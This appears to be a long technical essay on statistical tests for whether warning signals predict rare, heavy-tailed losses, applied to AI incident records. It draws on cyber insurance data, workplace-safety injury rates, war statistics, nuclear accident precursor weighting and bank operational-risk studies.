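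A safer approach is to separately model the chance that a loss exceeds a moderate threshold and the distribution of losses above it. With a $3 million threshold, the likelihood-ratio statistics are 3.45 for the logistic model and 1.98 for the tail model. Their sum is 5.43, which gives a p-value of about 0.07 with two degrees of freedom. The alarm may be useful, but we can't tell from these data whether it predicts more large losses, a heavier tail or both.

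Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, proposes a mixture model for AI systems with little loss data. With probability 1 − ε, a loss comes from an ordinary distribution borrowed from a similar non-AI system, and with probability ε it comes from a heavy-tailed one. In this model, a signal could raise ε without affecting ordinary losses, as signal C did in the earlier invented table. Perrier suggests that experts choose ε and the shape of the tail until data are available. Their choices are useful for planning but are not evidence that a signal works.

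### A regression version of the tail model

Nicolau and Rodrigues (2024), in *A simple but powerful tail index regression*, show how to estimate the same model by least squares. Under a Pareto law, log(X/u) is an exponential variable divided by α(x). Taking logs again gives

−ln ln(X/u) − 0.577 = a + b·x + error

The error term has a finite variance of π²/6 at every α, so ordinary regression works. When the model is right, the typical error of the regression estimates is about 1.28 times that of maximum likelihood estimates.

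Least squares is more precise than maximum likelihood if an important cause of heavy tails is missing from the model. Nicolau and Rodrigues consider a missing variable that is unrelated to the indicator. Both methods still give the right slope, but the variance of the likelihood estimate grows faster with the missing variable's effect. By their formulas, the methods are about equally precise when one standard deviation of the missing variable changes α by a factor of 1.9. When the factor is 2.7, the least-squares standard error is about 24% smaller than the likelihood one.

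Taking logs twice also makes the new outcome extreme for a loss just above the threshold and undefined for a loss exactly at the threshold. Four of the 20 monthly losses are exactly $1 million, so the method can't use them with a threshold of $1 million.

Both methods need losses above the threshold to follow a power law. *High-Dimensional Tail Index Regression* (2024), which handles many indicators at once, assumes they follow one exactly. *Efficient Federated Estimation and Inference for High-Dimensional Tail Index Regression* (2026) says that testing effects on the tail index "remains challenging".

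### Cyber losses with a changing tail

For an excess y over the threshold, the log-likelihood of the generalised Pareto distribution is

log L = Σ [log α(x) − log σ(x) − (1 + α(x))·log(1 + y/σ(x))]

Here σ sets the scale, and both σ and α can depend on the indicator through a log link. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (Malavasi, Peters and colleagues, 2021) used this model for severity and a Poisson model for frequency. Its data came from the Advisen database, which had 132,126 cyber incidents, 3,792 of them with both a loss amount and the necessary company details. The predictors included the year, the company's size and sector, and whether an incident was linked to other losses.

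They fitted a separate model to each of 14 types of incident. For malicious data breaches, with 619 losses above the threshold, the tail of the loss distribution was lighter in healthcare and heavier when a breach was linked to several losses in one company. Such a link could serve as a warning only if the company knew of it before the main loss.

Some results are hard to interpret. According to the text, privacy incidents became less severe over time, but for unauthorised contact or disclosure, the largest privacy category, the time coefficient for α is negative, which under the study's rule means a heavier tail. The thresholds are also doubtful. The researchers chose the lowest threshold at which a test did not reject the generalised Pareto distribution, and for eight of the 14 types that threshold excluded no losses. One of those eight types had only 16 losses, too few for the test to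 detect a poor fit.

As a check, Malavasi and colleagues replaced losses with their ranks. Only the year, a medium number of employees and being in the US remained significant, and they concluded that extreme events had driven most of the earlier findings. But a rank regression can miss a change in the tail, so the check doesn't show whether the other effects were real or due to a few chance events.

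Forecasting later losses is a better check. Malavasi, Peters and colleagues (2024), in *Cyber Risk Taxonomies*, fitted severity models to five years of data at a time and forecast the next year's losses. They compared seven ways of sorting incidents into types with two baselines, one that used no types and one that assigned types at random. Only one of the seven did significantly better than both baselines on a score that emphasises the largest losses. They warn that their tests may have low power, so types may still carry some information about severity.

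The paper recommends using incident types to model frequency only, but its evidence for this is weaker than it suggests. Its frequency test can show that two forecasts differ, but not that one is more accurate. For Advisen's own types, the test's p-value was above 0.05 in five of the nine years, although the text says every comparison was significant.

### Student-t and stable errors

Another likelihood approach keeps the predictive regression, y = a + b·x + u, and gives the error u a heavy-tailed distribution. With a Student-t distribution, the degrees of freedom equal the tail index. Apart from terms that don't depend on the error, the log-likelihood is

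log L = −((α + 1)/2)·Σ log[1 + u²/(α·s²)]

where s is the scale. An error's influence on the fitted line is proportional to u/(α·s² + u²), which rises at first and then falls towards zero. With α = 1.5 and s = $2 million, a loss $395 million above the line has about 1/80 of the influence of a loss $2 million above it. The method therefore behaves like the robust tests and gives a disaster even less influence than least absolute deviations does.

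Stable distributions can also model skewed losses, but most have no simple formula for their density, so software has to compute the likelihood numerically.

In both models the indicator shifts every loss by the same amount, so an analyst studying disasters also has to let it change the scale or the tail index.

### Poisson pseudo-likelihood for total losses

Some analysts apply the Poisson formula to money. Poisson pseudo-maximum likelihood, or PPML, models the mean loss as

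μ(t) = E(t)·e^(a + b·x(t−1))

and maximises Σ [y(t)·log μ(t) − μ(t)], although dollar losses are not Poisson counts. With a finite mean and the right equation for it, the estimate of b approaches the true value as the data grow. PPML also accepts months with no loss, so economists often use it for trade between countries.

Its t-statistic can be badly wrong when one loss dominates. In the 20-month example with equal exposure, e^b is the ratio of the means, 44.4/2.4 = 18.5, so b is 2.92. Its heteroskedasticity-robust standard error is 0.86, which gives t = 3.39 and p ≈ 0.0007. Swapping the $400 million loss with the $5 million loss from a quiet month gives t = −2.33 and p ≈ 0.02. The alarm then seems to predict much smaller losses, and the result is still significant.

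This happens because b is the logarithm of a ratio. As a disaster gets larger, b keeps moving further from zero, but the disaster can't add more than about 0.95 to the standard error when each group has ten months. The least-squares t-statistic for the difference in means has the opposite problem, because it stays near 1 as the disaster grows.

Egger and colleagues proved that the usual t-statistic also fails in very large samples when α is between 1 and 2, for the same reasons as in least squares. Their repair is an m-out-of-n bootstrap. Like subsampling, it takes its critical values from smaller parts of the data, but it draws those parts at random:

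1. Fit the model to all N countries and keep the estimate b̂ and its standard error.
2. Draw about N^0.7 countries at random without replacement, and refit the model to the flows among them.
3. Subtract b̂ from the new estimate and divide by the new standard error.
4. Repeat this 300 to 500 times, and use the 2.5% and 97.5% points of the results in place of −1.96 and 1.96.

The method doesn't require estimating α. The researchers also tried estimating the tail and simulating the stable distribution that theory predicts, but this performed worse in all their simulations, partly because it depends on the tail threshold.

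The table shows how often 95% confidence intervals contained the true value in their simulations with a yes/no indicator. The first column of results uses 9,900 country pairs, with the indicator on for 2% of them. The other two columns use 2,450 pairs, with the indicator on for 20%.

| α | Usual interval, on for 2% | Usual interval, on for 20% | Bootstrap, on for 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite variance | 93.1% | 93.0% | 97.0% |
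| 1.8 | 87.1% | 89.5% | 94.2% |
| 1.5 | 82.2% | 87.1% | 90.9% |
| 1.2 | 77.3% | 78.8% | 88.2% |

At α = 1.2, a test at the 5% level would find a rare indicator significant about 23% of the time even if it had no predictive value. For the more common indicator, the bootstrap removes more than half of the excess error, but it still misses the true value 12% of the time at α = 1.2.

The rule is harder to apply to monthly incident records. It would draw eight months from 20, and some draws would contain very few months with the alarm on, or very few with it off. If bad months come in runs, the analyst would also need to draw blocks of consecutive months, as with permutation tests.

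### What a correct tail model gains

When a tail model is right, it needs less data than a robust test. Suppose losses follow a Pareto distribution with the same minimum in both groups, and the tail index α falls from 1.5 to 1.2 after a warning. To detect this 80% of the time, the likelihood-ratio test needs about 315 losses in each group, the rank test about 425 and a comparison of medians about 670. A t-test on log losses needs about 320, because it uses the same averages of log losses as the likelihood-ratio test. The likelihood-ratio test offers little extra power over the t-test here. Its main advantage is that it estimates how much the chance of a disaster changes.

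Likelihood models can also use losses that are still growing or are recorded only up to an insurance limit. For such a loss, the analyst enters the probability of exceeding the known amount instead of the density at that amount. Albrecher and Beirlant show that the estimate of α then becomes the number of fully known losses divided by the sum of all the log ratios. If the $400 million loss is only a lower bound, α after an alarm falls from 0.55 to 9/18.23 = 0.49, LR rises to 4.85 and p falls to about 0.03. Albrecher and Beirlant caution that large claims often take longer to settle, which breaks the usual assumption that a loss's size is unrelated to whether its final amount is known.

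An analyst who doubts the Pareto law can still use LR as the test statistic in a permutation test. Of the 184,756 ways to place the alarm labels in the 20-month example, 5,790 give an LR at least as large as the observed one, so p is 0.031. This supports an association between the alarm and losses, but it does not support the claims that the tail index changed or that a $100 million loss has an 8% chance after an alarm.

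Dependence between incidents can make both kinds of test overstate the evidence. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) points out that when a shared AI model fails, every company that relies on it can suffer a loss at the same time. If each of the 20 losses appeared twice in the data, LR would double to 8.17 and p would fall from 0.04 to 0.004, even though the copies add no information. Shuffling the copies separately would also exaggerate the evidence, which is another reason to group losses that share a cause.

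## When there are too few serious incidents

Records of AI harm contain few serious incidents, and changing the statistical model doesn't add any. The minimum number needed to support a conclusion depends only on incident counts, not on how far each loss exceeds the threshold, so the tail index doesn't affect it.

### Minimum counts

Suppose that serious incidents occur independently of each other, at one steady rate per unit of exposure after an alarm and another steady rate otherwise. Let q be the share of exposure that follows an alarm, and r the ratio of the first rate to the second. Given the total number of serious incidents, k, each one follows an alarm with probability

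w = q·r / (q·r + 1 − q)

and the number that do so has a binomial distribution. If the alarm is useless, r is 1 and w equals q.

If an alarm is on half the time, the most extreme possible result is that all k serious incidents happen while it is on, or all happen while it is off. A useless alarm produces this with probability 2·(½)^k, which is 0.0625 for five incidents and 0.031 for six. A two-sided p-value below 0.05 therefore requires at least six serious incidents.

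An alarm that is on less often can be tested with fewer incidents. If a useless alarm is on 10% of the time, there is a 1% chance (0.1²) that two incidents both follow it. But two incidents seldom both follow a good alarm either. If an alarm that is on 10% of the time triples the incident rate, each incident has a 25% chance of following it, and both do only 6% of the time. The analyst also has to know how many alarms people checked, because if 20 useless, independent alarms are each on 10% of the time, there is an 18% chance that at least one preceded both incidents.

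To detect an effect 80% of the time with a two-sided 5% test, the analyst needs roughly

k = [1.96·√(q(1 − q)) + 0.84·√(w(1 − w))]² / (w − q)²

The first term in the brackets keeps the false rejection rate at 5%, and the second gives the test its power. If an alarm is on half the time and the incident rate is twice as high while it is on, w is 2/3 and k is 69.

| Alarm on | Rate after an alarm | Share of incidents that follow an alarm, w | Serious incidents needed |
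|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | Doubled | 67% | 69 |
| 50% | Tripled | 75% | 29 |
| 10% | Doubled | 18% | 125 |
| 10% | Tripled | 25% | 41 |

The rare alarm can reach significance with two incidents, but reliable detection takes 69, compared with 29 for the common alarm. Both figures are slightly too low because they use a normal approximation. An exact binomial test has a power of about 74% with 69 incidents for the rare alarm and about 71% with 29 for the common one. An operator with two serious incidents a year would need more than 34 years to record 69.

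The result depends on the assumptions as well as the formula. If faults cause incidents in pairs, 69 incidents provide about as much evidence as 35 independent ones. If incidents set off the alarm, or if the rate drifts while the alarm's settings change, the binomial distribution does not apply.

### Four months against none

In the 20-month example, losses exceeded $5 million in four of the ten months after an alarm and in none of the other ten. For Fisher's exact test, the analyst takes the number of serious months as given and counts the ways to place them. Of the 4,845 ways to choose four months from 20, 210 put all four after an alarm and another 210 put all four in the other months, so p is 420/4,845, or 0.087.

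If five serious months had followed an alarm and no others had occurred, the p-value would have been 0.033, so five would have been enough here instead of the usual six. This is because a month can count as serious only once, so each serious month that follows an alarm leaves fewer months after alarms in which another can occur. In a record of 60 months, half of them after an alarm, the same five-to-none split gives a p-value of 0.052, and the minimum is six again.

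The logistic model does worse. Its estimated odds ratio is infinite here because the likelihood keeps rising as the estimated odds in quiet months fall towards zero, a problem called separation. Software often stops at a huge coefficient with an even larger standard error, so the t-statistic is close to zero and understates the evidence. The likelihood ratio test overstates it. The test statistic of 6.56 gives p = 0.01 under the usual chi-squared approximation, but 8.7% of all placements are at least as lopsided as the observed one.

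David Firth's correction gives a finite estimate. Instead of log L, the analyst maximises

log L + ½·log|I|

where |I| is the determinant of the information matrix, which measures how precisely the data determine the coefficients. With an on/off alarm, this is the same as adding ½ to each of the four counts. The odds ratio above $5 million becomes (4.5 × 10.5)/(0.5 × 6.5), or about 15. Its logarithm has a standard error of √(1/4.5 + 1/6.5 + 1/0.5 + 1/10.5), or 1.57, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.7 to 320.

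| Threshold ($ million) | Serious months, alarm on and off | Fisher p | Firth odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 and 2 | 0.17 | 4.9 | 0.8 to 31 |
| 5 | 4 and 0 | 0.087 | 15 | 0.7 to 320 |
| 10 | 2 and 0 | 0.47 | 6.2 | 0.3 to 150 |
| 100 | 1 and 0 | 1 | 3.3 | 0.1 to 92 |

Only one event meets the $100 million threshold, and it had to fall either among the cases with an alarm or among those without one. The data are compatible with the odds of a disaster being anywhere from almost 90% lower to 90 times higher when there is an alarm.

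Even the interval at $5 million depends on how the analyst calculates it. The one above treats the estimated log odds ratio as normally distributed. An alternative is to include every odds ratio whose likelihood is close enough to the maximum. *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (Cunen and Hjort, 2020) notes that this usually gives better calibrated intervals. Here it gives 1.2 to about 2,050, which excludes 1 and would make the alarm look significant. The exact test is the better guide, since a useless alarm produces a split this lopsided 8.7% of the time. The estimated odds ratio also depends on the ½ added to each count. Adding 0.1 instead would give 68, and adding 1 would give 7.9.

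### Other methods at the same counts

Estimating a high quantile of losses depends on the same rare losses as counting those above a threshold. Ten months have a 90% chance of containing no loss above the 99th percentile. Without a model of the tail, the analyst needs 299 months before the largest recorded loss is a 95% upper limit for that percentile, since 0.99^299 is just below 0.05. These must all be months that follow an alarm, which add up to about 25 years, and the analyst needs a similar record of months without an alarm for comparison.

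Subsampling fails because most of the blocks used to compute its critical values contain no disaster. With 20 months of data and six-month blocks, a single disaster appears in at most six of the 15 overlapping blocks, so the critical values mostly reflect ordinary months.

A regression of the tail index α on the alarm cannot be estimated above $5 million, because no losses that large occurred without an alarm. Even with six losses above the threshold in each group, the standard error of the log ratio of the two indices would be √(1/6 + 1/6), or 0.58, and the test would have 80% power only if α fell from 1.5 to about 0.3. That fall is far larger than the differences in α between the kinds of cyber loss described earlier.

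A Bayesian model still gives an answer with so few incidents, but that answer depends mostly on the prior. Suppose an analyst thinks that an alarm, which is on half the time, is either useless or triples the rate of serious incidents. After one disaster that follows an alarm, the odds that the alarm works rise by a factor of 0.75/0.5, or 1.5. Someone who gave it a 10% chance now gives it 14%, and someone who gave it 50% now gives it 60%. The factor would be only 2 even if the alternative to a useless alarm were one that preceded every disaster. If we treat the four months above $5 million as four independent incidents, the same two people end at 36% and 84%, so they still disagree about whether the alarm probably works.

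A prior based on other records is more useful than one based on opinion because it in effect adds incidents to the data.

### Pooling across systems and borrowing from other fields

Actuaries have long combined sparse counts from many policyholders. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* points to one such method, known as Bühlmann–Straub credibility. In its Poisson–gamma form, a company with k incidents in exposure E gets the estimated rate

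Z·(k/E) + (1 − Z)·m, with Z = E/(E + c)

where m is the average rate across companies, and c is large when companies are alike. Suppose that m is 0.5 incidents per million tasks and c is 8 million tasks. A company with three incidents in 2 million tasks has a raw rate of 1.5, but Z is 0.2 and its estimate is 0.7. This assumes that nothing known in advance sets the company apart from the others. If it alone lets its agents move money, the group average may pull its estimate far too low.

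That formula pools rates. To test a signal, the analyst has to pool its effect. If each company's estimate y has a known standard error σ and all of them measure the same effect, the most precise average is

Σ(y/σ²) / Σ(1/σ²), with standard error 1/√Σ(1/σ²)

Suppose 12 companies each have an alarm that is on half the time, and each records four serious incidents after an alarm and two at other times. Each company's log rate ratio has a standard error of √(1/4 + 1/2), or 0.87, and pooling the 12 estimates reduces it to 0.25. A doubled rate is then 2.8 standard errors from no effect, so the power is about 80%. The companies have 72 incidents in total, close to the 69 that a single company would need for the same power.

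Pooling helps less if the alarm works better in some companies than in others. Cunen and Hjort describe a model in which the true effects vary around an average, with standard deviation τ. If τ is 0.7 on the log scale, about two-thirds of companies have a rate ratio between 1 and 4, and the number of companies needed rises from 13 to 21. Pooling also assumes that incidents are independent, which would be false if a defect in a shared AI model caused several of them.

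Companies may also record severity in different ways. Cunen and Hjort combine 11 trials of drugs that reduce bleeding after childbirth. Six trials reported average blood loss, while five reported only how many patients lost more than 500 ml. They add the log-likelihoods from all 11 and estimate a reduction of 84 ml, with a 95% interval of 73 to 94 ml. Adding likelihoods also works for companies that have no serious incidents on one side of the comparison, whose separate estimates would be infinite. But the five trials that reported only counts help to estimate the average only because the model assumes that blood loss is normally distributed with a common spread. With heavy-tailed losses, an analyst can learn little about the mean from the number of incidents above $5 million without also knowing the shape of the tail.

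An analyst can take the tail exponent, α, from data in another field. Four in ten alarm months had losses above $5 million. If losses above that amount follow a Pareto law, the chance that losses in an alarm month exceed $100 million is 0.4·(5/100)^α. This is about 1% with the French cybercrime estimate of α = 1.24, 2.7% with α = 0.9, and 0.4% with α = 1.5. These figures may help an insurer set a price, but they don't help test the alarm. Using the same α for months with and without an alarm assumes that the alarm has the same proportional effect at $100 million as at $5 million, which is the claim in doubt.

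### Minor incidents as a substitute outcome

Minor incidents are common enough to count, so we can test whether a signal predicts them. But a signal that predicts minor incidents may not predict serious ones, even if minor and serious incidents are correlated. For example, if the signal has a correlation of 0.5 with minor incidents, and minor incidents have a correlation of 0.3 with serious ones, the correlation between the signal and serious incidents can be anywhere from −0.68 to 0.98.

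Workplace safety has relied on the second link since the 1930s, when Herbert Heinrich proposed that each major injury is accompanied by 29 minor ones and 300 near misses. Many companies judge their safety by the total recordable incident rate (TRIR), the number of injuries per 200,000 hours worked that need more than first aid. Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2021), in *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, tested whether this rate tracks deaths. They collected monthly counts of recordable injuries, deaths and hours worked from ten construction companies. They fitted several regression models to each company's record, kept the best one, and used simulations to check how well it predicted later injury rates.

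"The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance" found no discernible association between the injury rate and deaths. It also found that 96% to 98% of the variation in the injury rate was random, and that predicting future rates reasonably well required at least 100 months of data. In an example from the paper, one injury in 200,000 hours is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.18 to 5.66, and two injuries with 0.55 to 7.29, so a doubling from one period to the next is almost no evidence that the true rate has changed.

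The finding about deaths is weaker than it sounds because the paper gives no number of deaths, effect size or confidence interval. Readers can't tell whether the estimate was precise and near zero or the test had little power. The size of the data set is also doubtful. Hallowell and colleagues' 2020 report of the same study gives 17 years of data in its key take-aways but 15 in its main text, and both versions give a total of 3.26 trillion hours. At 2,000 hours per worker per year, that would require about 109 million full-time workers at ten companies for 15 years. If the hours were meant to be in billions, the total would be about 109,000 workers, which is far more plausible. Either way, the test is limited by the number of deaths rather than the number of hours.

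The best evidence on the other side comes from mining. Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, followed 27,446 US mines from 2000 to 2012. In 668 cases, a mine had at least one death in a year. They used logistic regression to predict such years from the same mine's incidents in the year before, first with each type of incident alone and then with all types together and the hours worked:

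| One more incident in the year before | Odds ratio for a fatal year, alone | Odds ratio with hours and other incidents (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 (1.05 to 1.82) |
| Injury with lost or restricted days | 1.10 | 1.01 (0.99 to 1.02) |
| Other reportable injury | 1.19 | 1.01 (0.98 to 1.04) |
| Reportable event without injury | 1.08 | 1.02 (1.01 to 1.03) |

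Much of the raw association reflects exposure, since larger mines have more injuries and more deaths. After the adjustment, the two ordinary kinds of injury no longer significantly predict deaths. These injuries make up most of a recordable injury rate, so the mining study partly supports Hallowell and colleagues. But the two kinds tend to occur at the same mines, with a correlation of 0.66, so a model that includes both may hide an effect they share.

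Near misses still predict deaths after the adjustment. Ten more near misses in a year are associated with about 22% higher odds of a death the following year. Mines have to report events such as roof falls, fires and explosions even when nobody is hurt, and unlike most minor injuries, these events are dangerous in themselves.

Yorio and Moore also tried shorter lags. With monthly data, every effect disappeared because almost all the counts were zero. Hallowell and colleagues used monthly counts, so their null result could have the same cause. *Heinrich Revisited* (2020), a later paper on US mines, again reports, with important caveats, that less severe incidents can predict deaths in the following year.

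Incidents can also go unreported or be misclassified. Cooper's *Take with a large pinch of salt* cites British estimates that workers leave 57% to 80% of incidents unreported, and an official study that found a quarter of injuries classed as less serious were major. Cooper concludes that the evidence is strong both for and against using injury rates to predict deaths.

Death rates are no better as a monthly measure. In *Measuring & Monitoring Safety Performance With High-Energy Control Assessments*, Oguz Erkal and Hallowell (2023) note that they are even less stable than injury rates because deaths are rarer, and propose counting safeguards instead. An observer lists every hazard with more than 1,500 joules of physical energy, the level at which contact will most likely kill or seriously injure someone, and records whether each has a control that works even if a worker makes a mistake. At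 one site, where a crew was lifting a shelter over a pipe, five of the nine hazards had such a control, for a score of 56%.

For AI agents that can move large sums, a similar measure might be the share that have a hard transfer limit. It would be available every month and would directly concern a way that serious losses happen. Someone would still need to show that systems with low scores have serious incidents more often, and pooled records are the most likely source of enough cases to test this.

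### How long a peace has to last

The longest-running dispute of this kind is about whether the risk of large wars between states has fallen since 1945. There have been fewer of them since then than in the decades before. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) summarises a test, first published in 2018, that uses data on 95 wars from 1823 to 2003. The sizes of wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths follow a power law whose density has an exponent of 1.53, so the tail index α is 0.53 and the mean is infinite.

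Clauset calls a war large if it is in the top quarter by battle deaths, with at least 26,625. There were 19 large wars between 1823 and 1939, or one every 6.2 years, and five between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years. To test whether chance alone could produce such a lull, Clauset kept the dates of all 95 wars, gave each a size drawn at random from the record, and repeated this many times. In 62% of the simulated histories, at least one stretch of 64 years or more had five or fewer large wars. We should therefore expect a lull like the one since 1940 even if nothing has changed.

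The simulation tests for a lull anywhere in the record. An analyst who had chosen 1940 in advance would have a stronger test. If the rate were constant, each of the 24 large wars would have a 64/181 chance of falling in the later period, and five or fewer would do so about 10% of the time. With only 24 wars, even a halving of the observed rate is not statistically significant.

Clauset then extended the simulations beyond 2003. If large wars continue at the slower post-war rate, it will take about another 100 years before the peace differs significantly from chance. With no large wars, it would take only a few decades less. In the Nautilus interview *Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile*, Clauset gives a range of 100 to 140 years and adds that a model that included where wars happened, who fought and why might shorten it. The record is too short to detect anything but a dramatic change,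 so the risk may have changed even though the test doesn't show it.

Other researchers have found changes by using more of the data. Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019), in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, compared the whole distribution of war sizes, not just the number of large wars. They found shifts around the 1830s, 1910, 1950 and 1994. They report that an earlier analysis by Hjort put the most likely change in 1965. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) puts the most likely change in 1947 but finds no noticeable decline in severity when it measures wars by raw battle deaths.

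The disagreement over dates is a reason for caution, and so is the difficulty of detecting changes. When Fagan and colleagues tried existing techniques on simulated power-law data with a single change halfway through 600 observations, most of them detected the wrong number of changes. A change in ordinary wars can also shift the whole distribution, so a shift does not by itself show that the largest wars have become less likely.

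An operator who repairs a fault and waits for evidence that serious incidents have become rarer faces the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose there were k serious incidents in the T years before the repair and none in the S years since. If the repair did nothing, all k would fall in the first period with probability

[T/(T + S)]^k

If the underlying incident rate hasn't changed, the probability of going just over eight years without an incident is below 5% after five incidents in the previous ten years. After a single incident in two years, it takes 38 years without another to reach that level.

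## Weighting several indicators and reporting the result

Few operators can wait for dozens of serious incidents before deciding which warnings to act on. In the meantime, they can estimate how close each near miss came to disaster and how much each alarm should change their estimate of the risk.

### Weighting near misses by what they could have become

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. A precursor is an event that could have led to core damage, the overheating of a reactor's fuel. Its weight is the estimated chance that it would have done so. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), analysts calculate the weight in one of two ways:

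- If something disturbed the plant, such as a loss of outside power, the weight is the chance of core damage given that event.
- If safety equipment was out of order but nothing called on it, the weight is the extra chance of core damage during that time.

Analysts start from a model of the plant that lists the combinations of failures leading to core damage. They mark whatever broke as failed, give the other equipment its usual chance of failing, and add up the chances of all the paths to core damage. The total is the event's weight. An event is a precursor if its weight is at least one in a million, though some reactor shutdowns have to pass a higher threshold. A precursor is "significant" if its weight is at least one in a thousand.

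The failure probabilities are estimated from past records. According to the National Academies' *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), the programme's first study compared the number of failures recorded between 1969 and 1979 with the number of times that tests or real events had required the equipment to work.

The NRC's *Loss of Offsite Power caused by High Winds during Derecho* (2021) gives the example of a storm that cut all six outside power sources at the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa on 10 August 2020. The reactor shut down automatically, and two diesel generators powered the safety systems for about 25 hours. Debris clogged a strainer in the cooling water supply to one generator, but operators bypassed the strainer, the generator kept running, and the core was not damaged.

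The analysts gave the storm a weight of 8 in 10,000. About 35% of that total came from the most likely path to core damage, in which both generators and both high-pressure cooling systems fail and operators do not restore power within 30 minutes. The NRC's *Condition Prohibited by Technical Specifications and Potential Loss of Safety Function* (2025) gave a faulty relief valve at a Texas plant a weight of 3 in a million, so the storm counts as much as about 270 such faults.

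The weights depend heavily on the model. If the model had not credited portable backup equipment, the storm's weight would have been about ten times as high. Hunter (2021) notes in *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2020 Annual Report* that another NRC assessment put the storm's weight between 2 in 10,000 and 2 in 1,000. The storm made up about 90% of the total weight of the seven precursors found in 2020, so uncertainty about its weight makes the year's total uncertain too.

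To track risk over time, the NRC adds up each year's weights and divides the total by the number of reactor-years of operation. A fault that lasted several years counts in each of them. From 2011 to 2020, the number of precursors per reactor-year fell sharply (p = 0.00001), but this weighted index showed no significant trend (p = 0.1).

A few events dominate the weighted index, much as a few disasters dominate a record of losses. In *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025), two of the 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024 account for about 65% of the total weight. If precursors occur independently, the count of 74 has a relative standard error of about 12%. The weighted total has a relative standard error of at least 46%, so it is no more precise than a count of five events. The weighted total is a closer measure of accident risk than the count, but changes in it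 take much longer to detect.

The sum of the weights also tends to overstate the risk. Suppose that a plant loses outside power once in ten years, its generator then fails 1% of the time, and core damage follows 10% of those failures. The expected number of accidents in 1,000 years is therefore 0.1. Over that time, the plant would have about 100 power cuts. The generator would work in 99 of them, each with a weight of 0.001, and fail in one, with a weight of 0.1. These weights add up to 0.199, almost twice the correct figure, because the sum counts the generator failure both as something that might have happened and as something that did. *Core damage frequency estimation using accident sequence precursor data* compares the sum with three other estimators to find out how much this bias matters in practice. The bias does less harm when analysts use the weights only to rank near misses.

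The NRC's list of significant precursors allows a rough check against real accidents. The weights from 1974 to 1979 add up to about 0.95, and there was one core-damage accident in those years, at Three Mile Island. The weights since 1980 add up to about 0.06, with no such accident. But one accident is compatible with an expected number anywhere from 0.03 to 5.6, so this check could reveal only a very large error in the weights.

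An operator of driverless cars could weight illegal passes of school buses in the same way. Suppose a child is in the car's path in 1 pass in 50, and the car would fail to stop 1 time in 100. An ordinary pass then has a weight of 1 in 5,000. If children are boarding, and the chance that one is in the path rises to 1 in 5, the weight is 1 in 500, so that pass counts as ten ordinary ones. These chances are hard to estimate. Nuclear analysts have decades of tests on pumps and valves, but a software update can change how an AI system fails, so earlier tests may no longer apply.

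Weights of this kind can draw attention to events that caused little harm only because of luck. Gomez and colleagues examined a database exposure on a platform for AI agents and rated its actual severity at 2 to 3 on a five-level scale, but its potential severity at 4 to 5 if someone had exploited it.

Each near miss should be weighted by its chance of passing a fixed severity threshold, as is done for core damage, rather than by its expected loss, which is infinite when the tail index α is 1 or less.

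### The likelihood ratio of an alarm

An alarm needs a different kind of weight, because it may come on for many reasons and have no single path to disaster. Its weight is the likelihood ratio, which compares how often the alarm is on before serious incidents with how often it is on otherwise. Suppose that 2% of months have a serious incident, and that the alarm is on before 60% of those months and before 10% of the others. Then

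likelihood ratio = 0.60/0.10 = 6

By Bayes' rule, the odds of a serious incident after an alarm are the usual odds multiplied by this ratio. The usual odds are 2 to 98, so the odds after an alarm are 12 to 98, a chance of 12/110, or about 11%.

Counting months gives the same answer. Out of 1,000 months, 20 have a serious incident. The alarm precedes 12 of those months and 98 of the other 980, so 12 of the 110 alarms are correct. When the alarm is off, the chance of a serious incident falls to 8 in 890, or about 0.9%.

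An alarm can raise the estimated risk more than fivefold and still be wrong about 89% of the time. Whether to act on it depends on the cost. If pausing a system costs $1 million and would prevent a $20 million loss, the pause is worth it when the chance of that loss is 11%, but not when it is 3%.

The difference between 11% and 3% can easily be due to chance. If the 60% comes from three incidents out of five, its exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 95%. That puts the likelihood ratio between about 1.5 and 9.5, and the chance of a serious incident after an alarm between about 3% and 16%.

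Even this range is too narrow, because it treats the 2% and the 10% as known. Five incidents at 2% a month imply about 250 months of data, with the alarm on before about 27 of those months. Three of those 27 months had a serious incident, and the exact interval for that share is about 2% to 29%.

### Whether past frequency or past severity predicts better

Banks have recorded enough losses to test whether a warning index should count past incidents or measure their size. *The information value of past losses in operational risk*, by Curti and Migueis, analysed 300,549 losses of at least $20,000 at 38 large US banks between 2000 and 2017. The losses came from causes such as fraud, system failures and legal settlements. Curti and Migueis used the number and average size of each bank's losses over four quarters to predict the logarithm of its total loss in the next quarter, controlling for the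 bank's size, capital and other features.

The frequency of past losses predicted the next quarter's total better than their average severity did. A 1% rise in the number of past losses was associated with a 0.85% higher total, while a 1% rise in average severity from its median was associated with a total only about 0.07% higher. Curti and Migueis give 0.39% for severity, which is too high because they entered it as log(1 + S), with S in millions of dollars. The median S was only about 0.2, so a 1% rise in S from there adds just 0.17% to 1 + S.

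Comparing one-standard-deviation differences in each measure avoids this problem of units. When the log measure of frequency is one standard deviation higher, the next quarter's total is about 3.1 times as large. For severity, the total is about 1.14 times as large. When the researchers compared each bank only with itself over time, the effect of frequency hardly changed, but the effect of severity was no longer significant.

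The size of past losses is more useful for predicting bad quarters. Curti and Migueis also estimated the 95th percentile of quarterly losses, a level that a bank should exceed about once in five years. A one-standard-deviation increase in severity raised this estimate by a factor of about 1.4 (p = 0.054), while the same increase in frequency raised it by a factor of about 3.2. In an earlier paper, *Predicting Operational Loss Exposure Using Past Losses* (2016), they also found that frequency measures were the most useful for predicting the tail.

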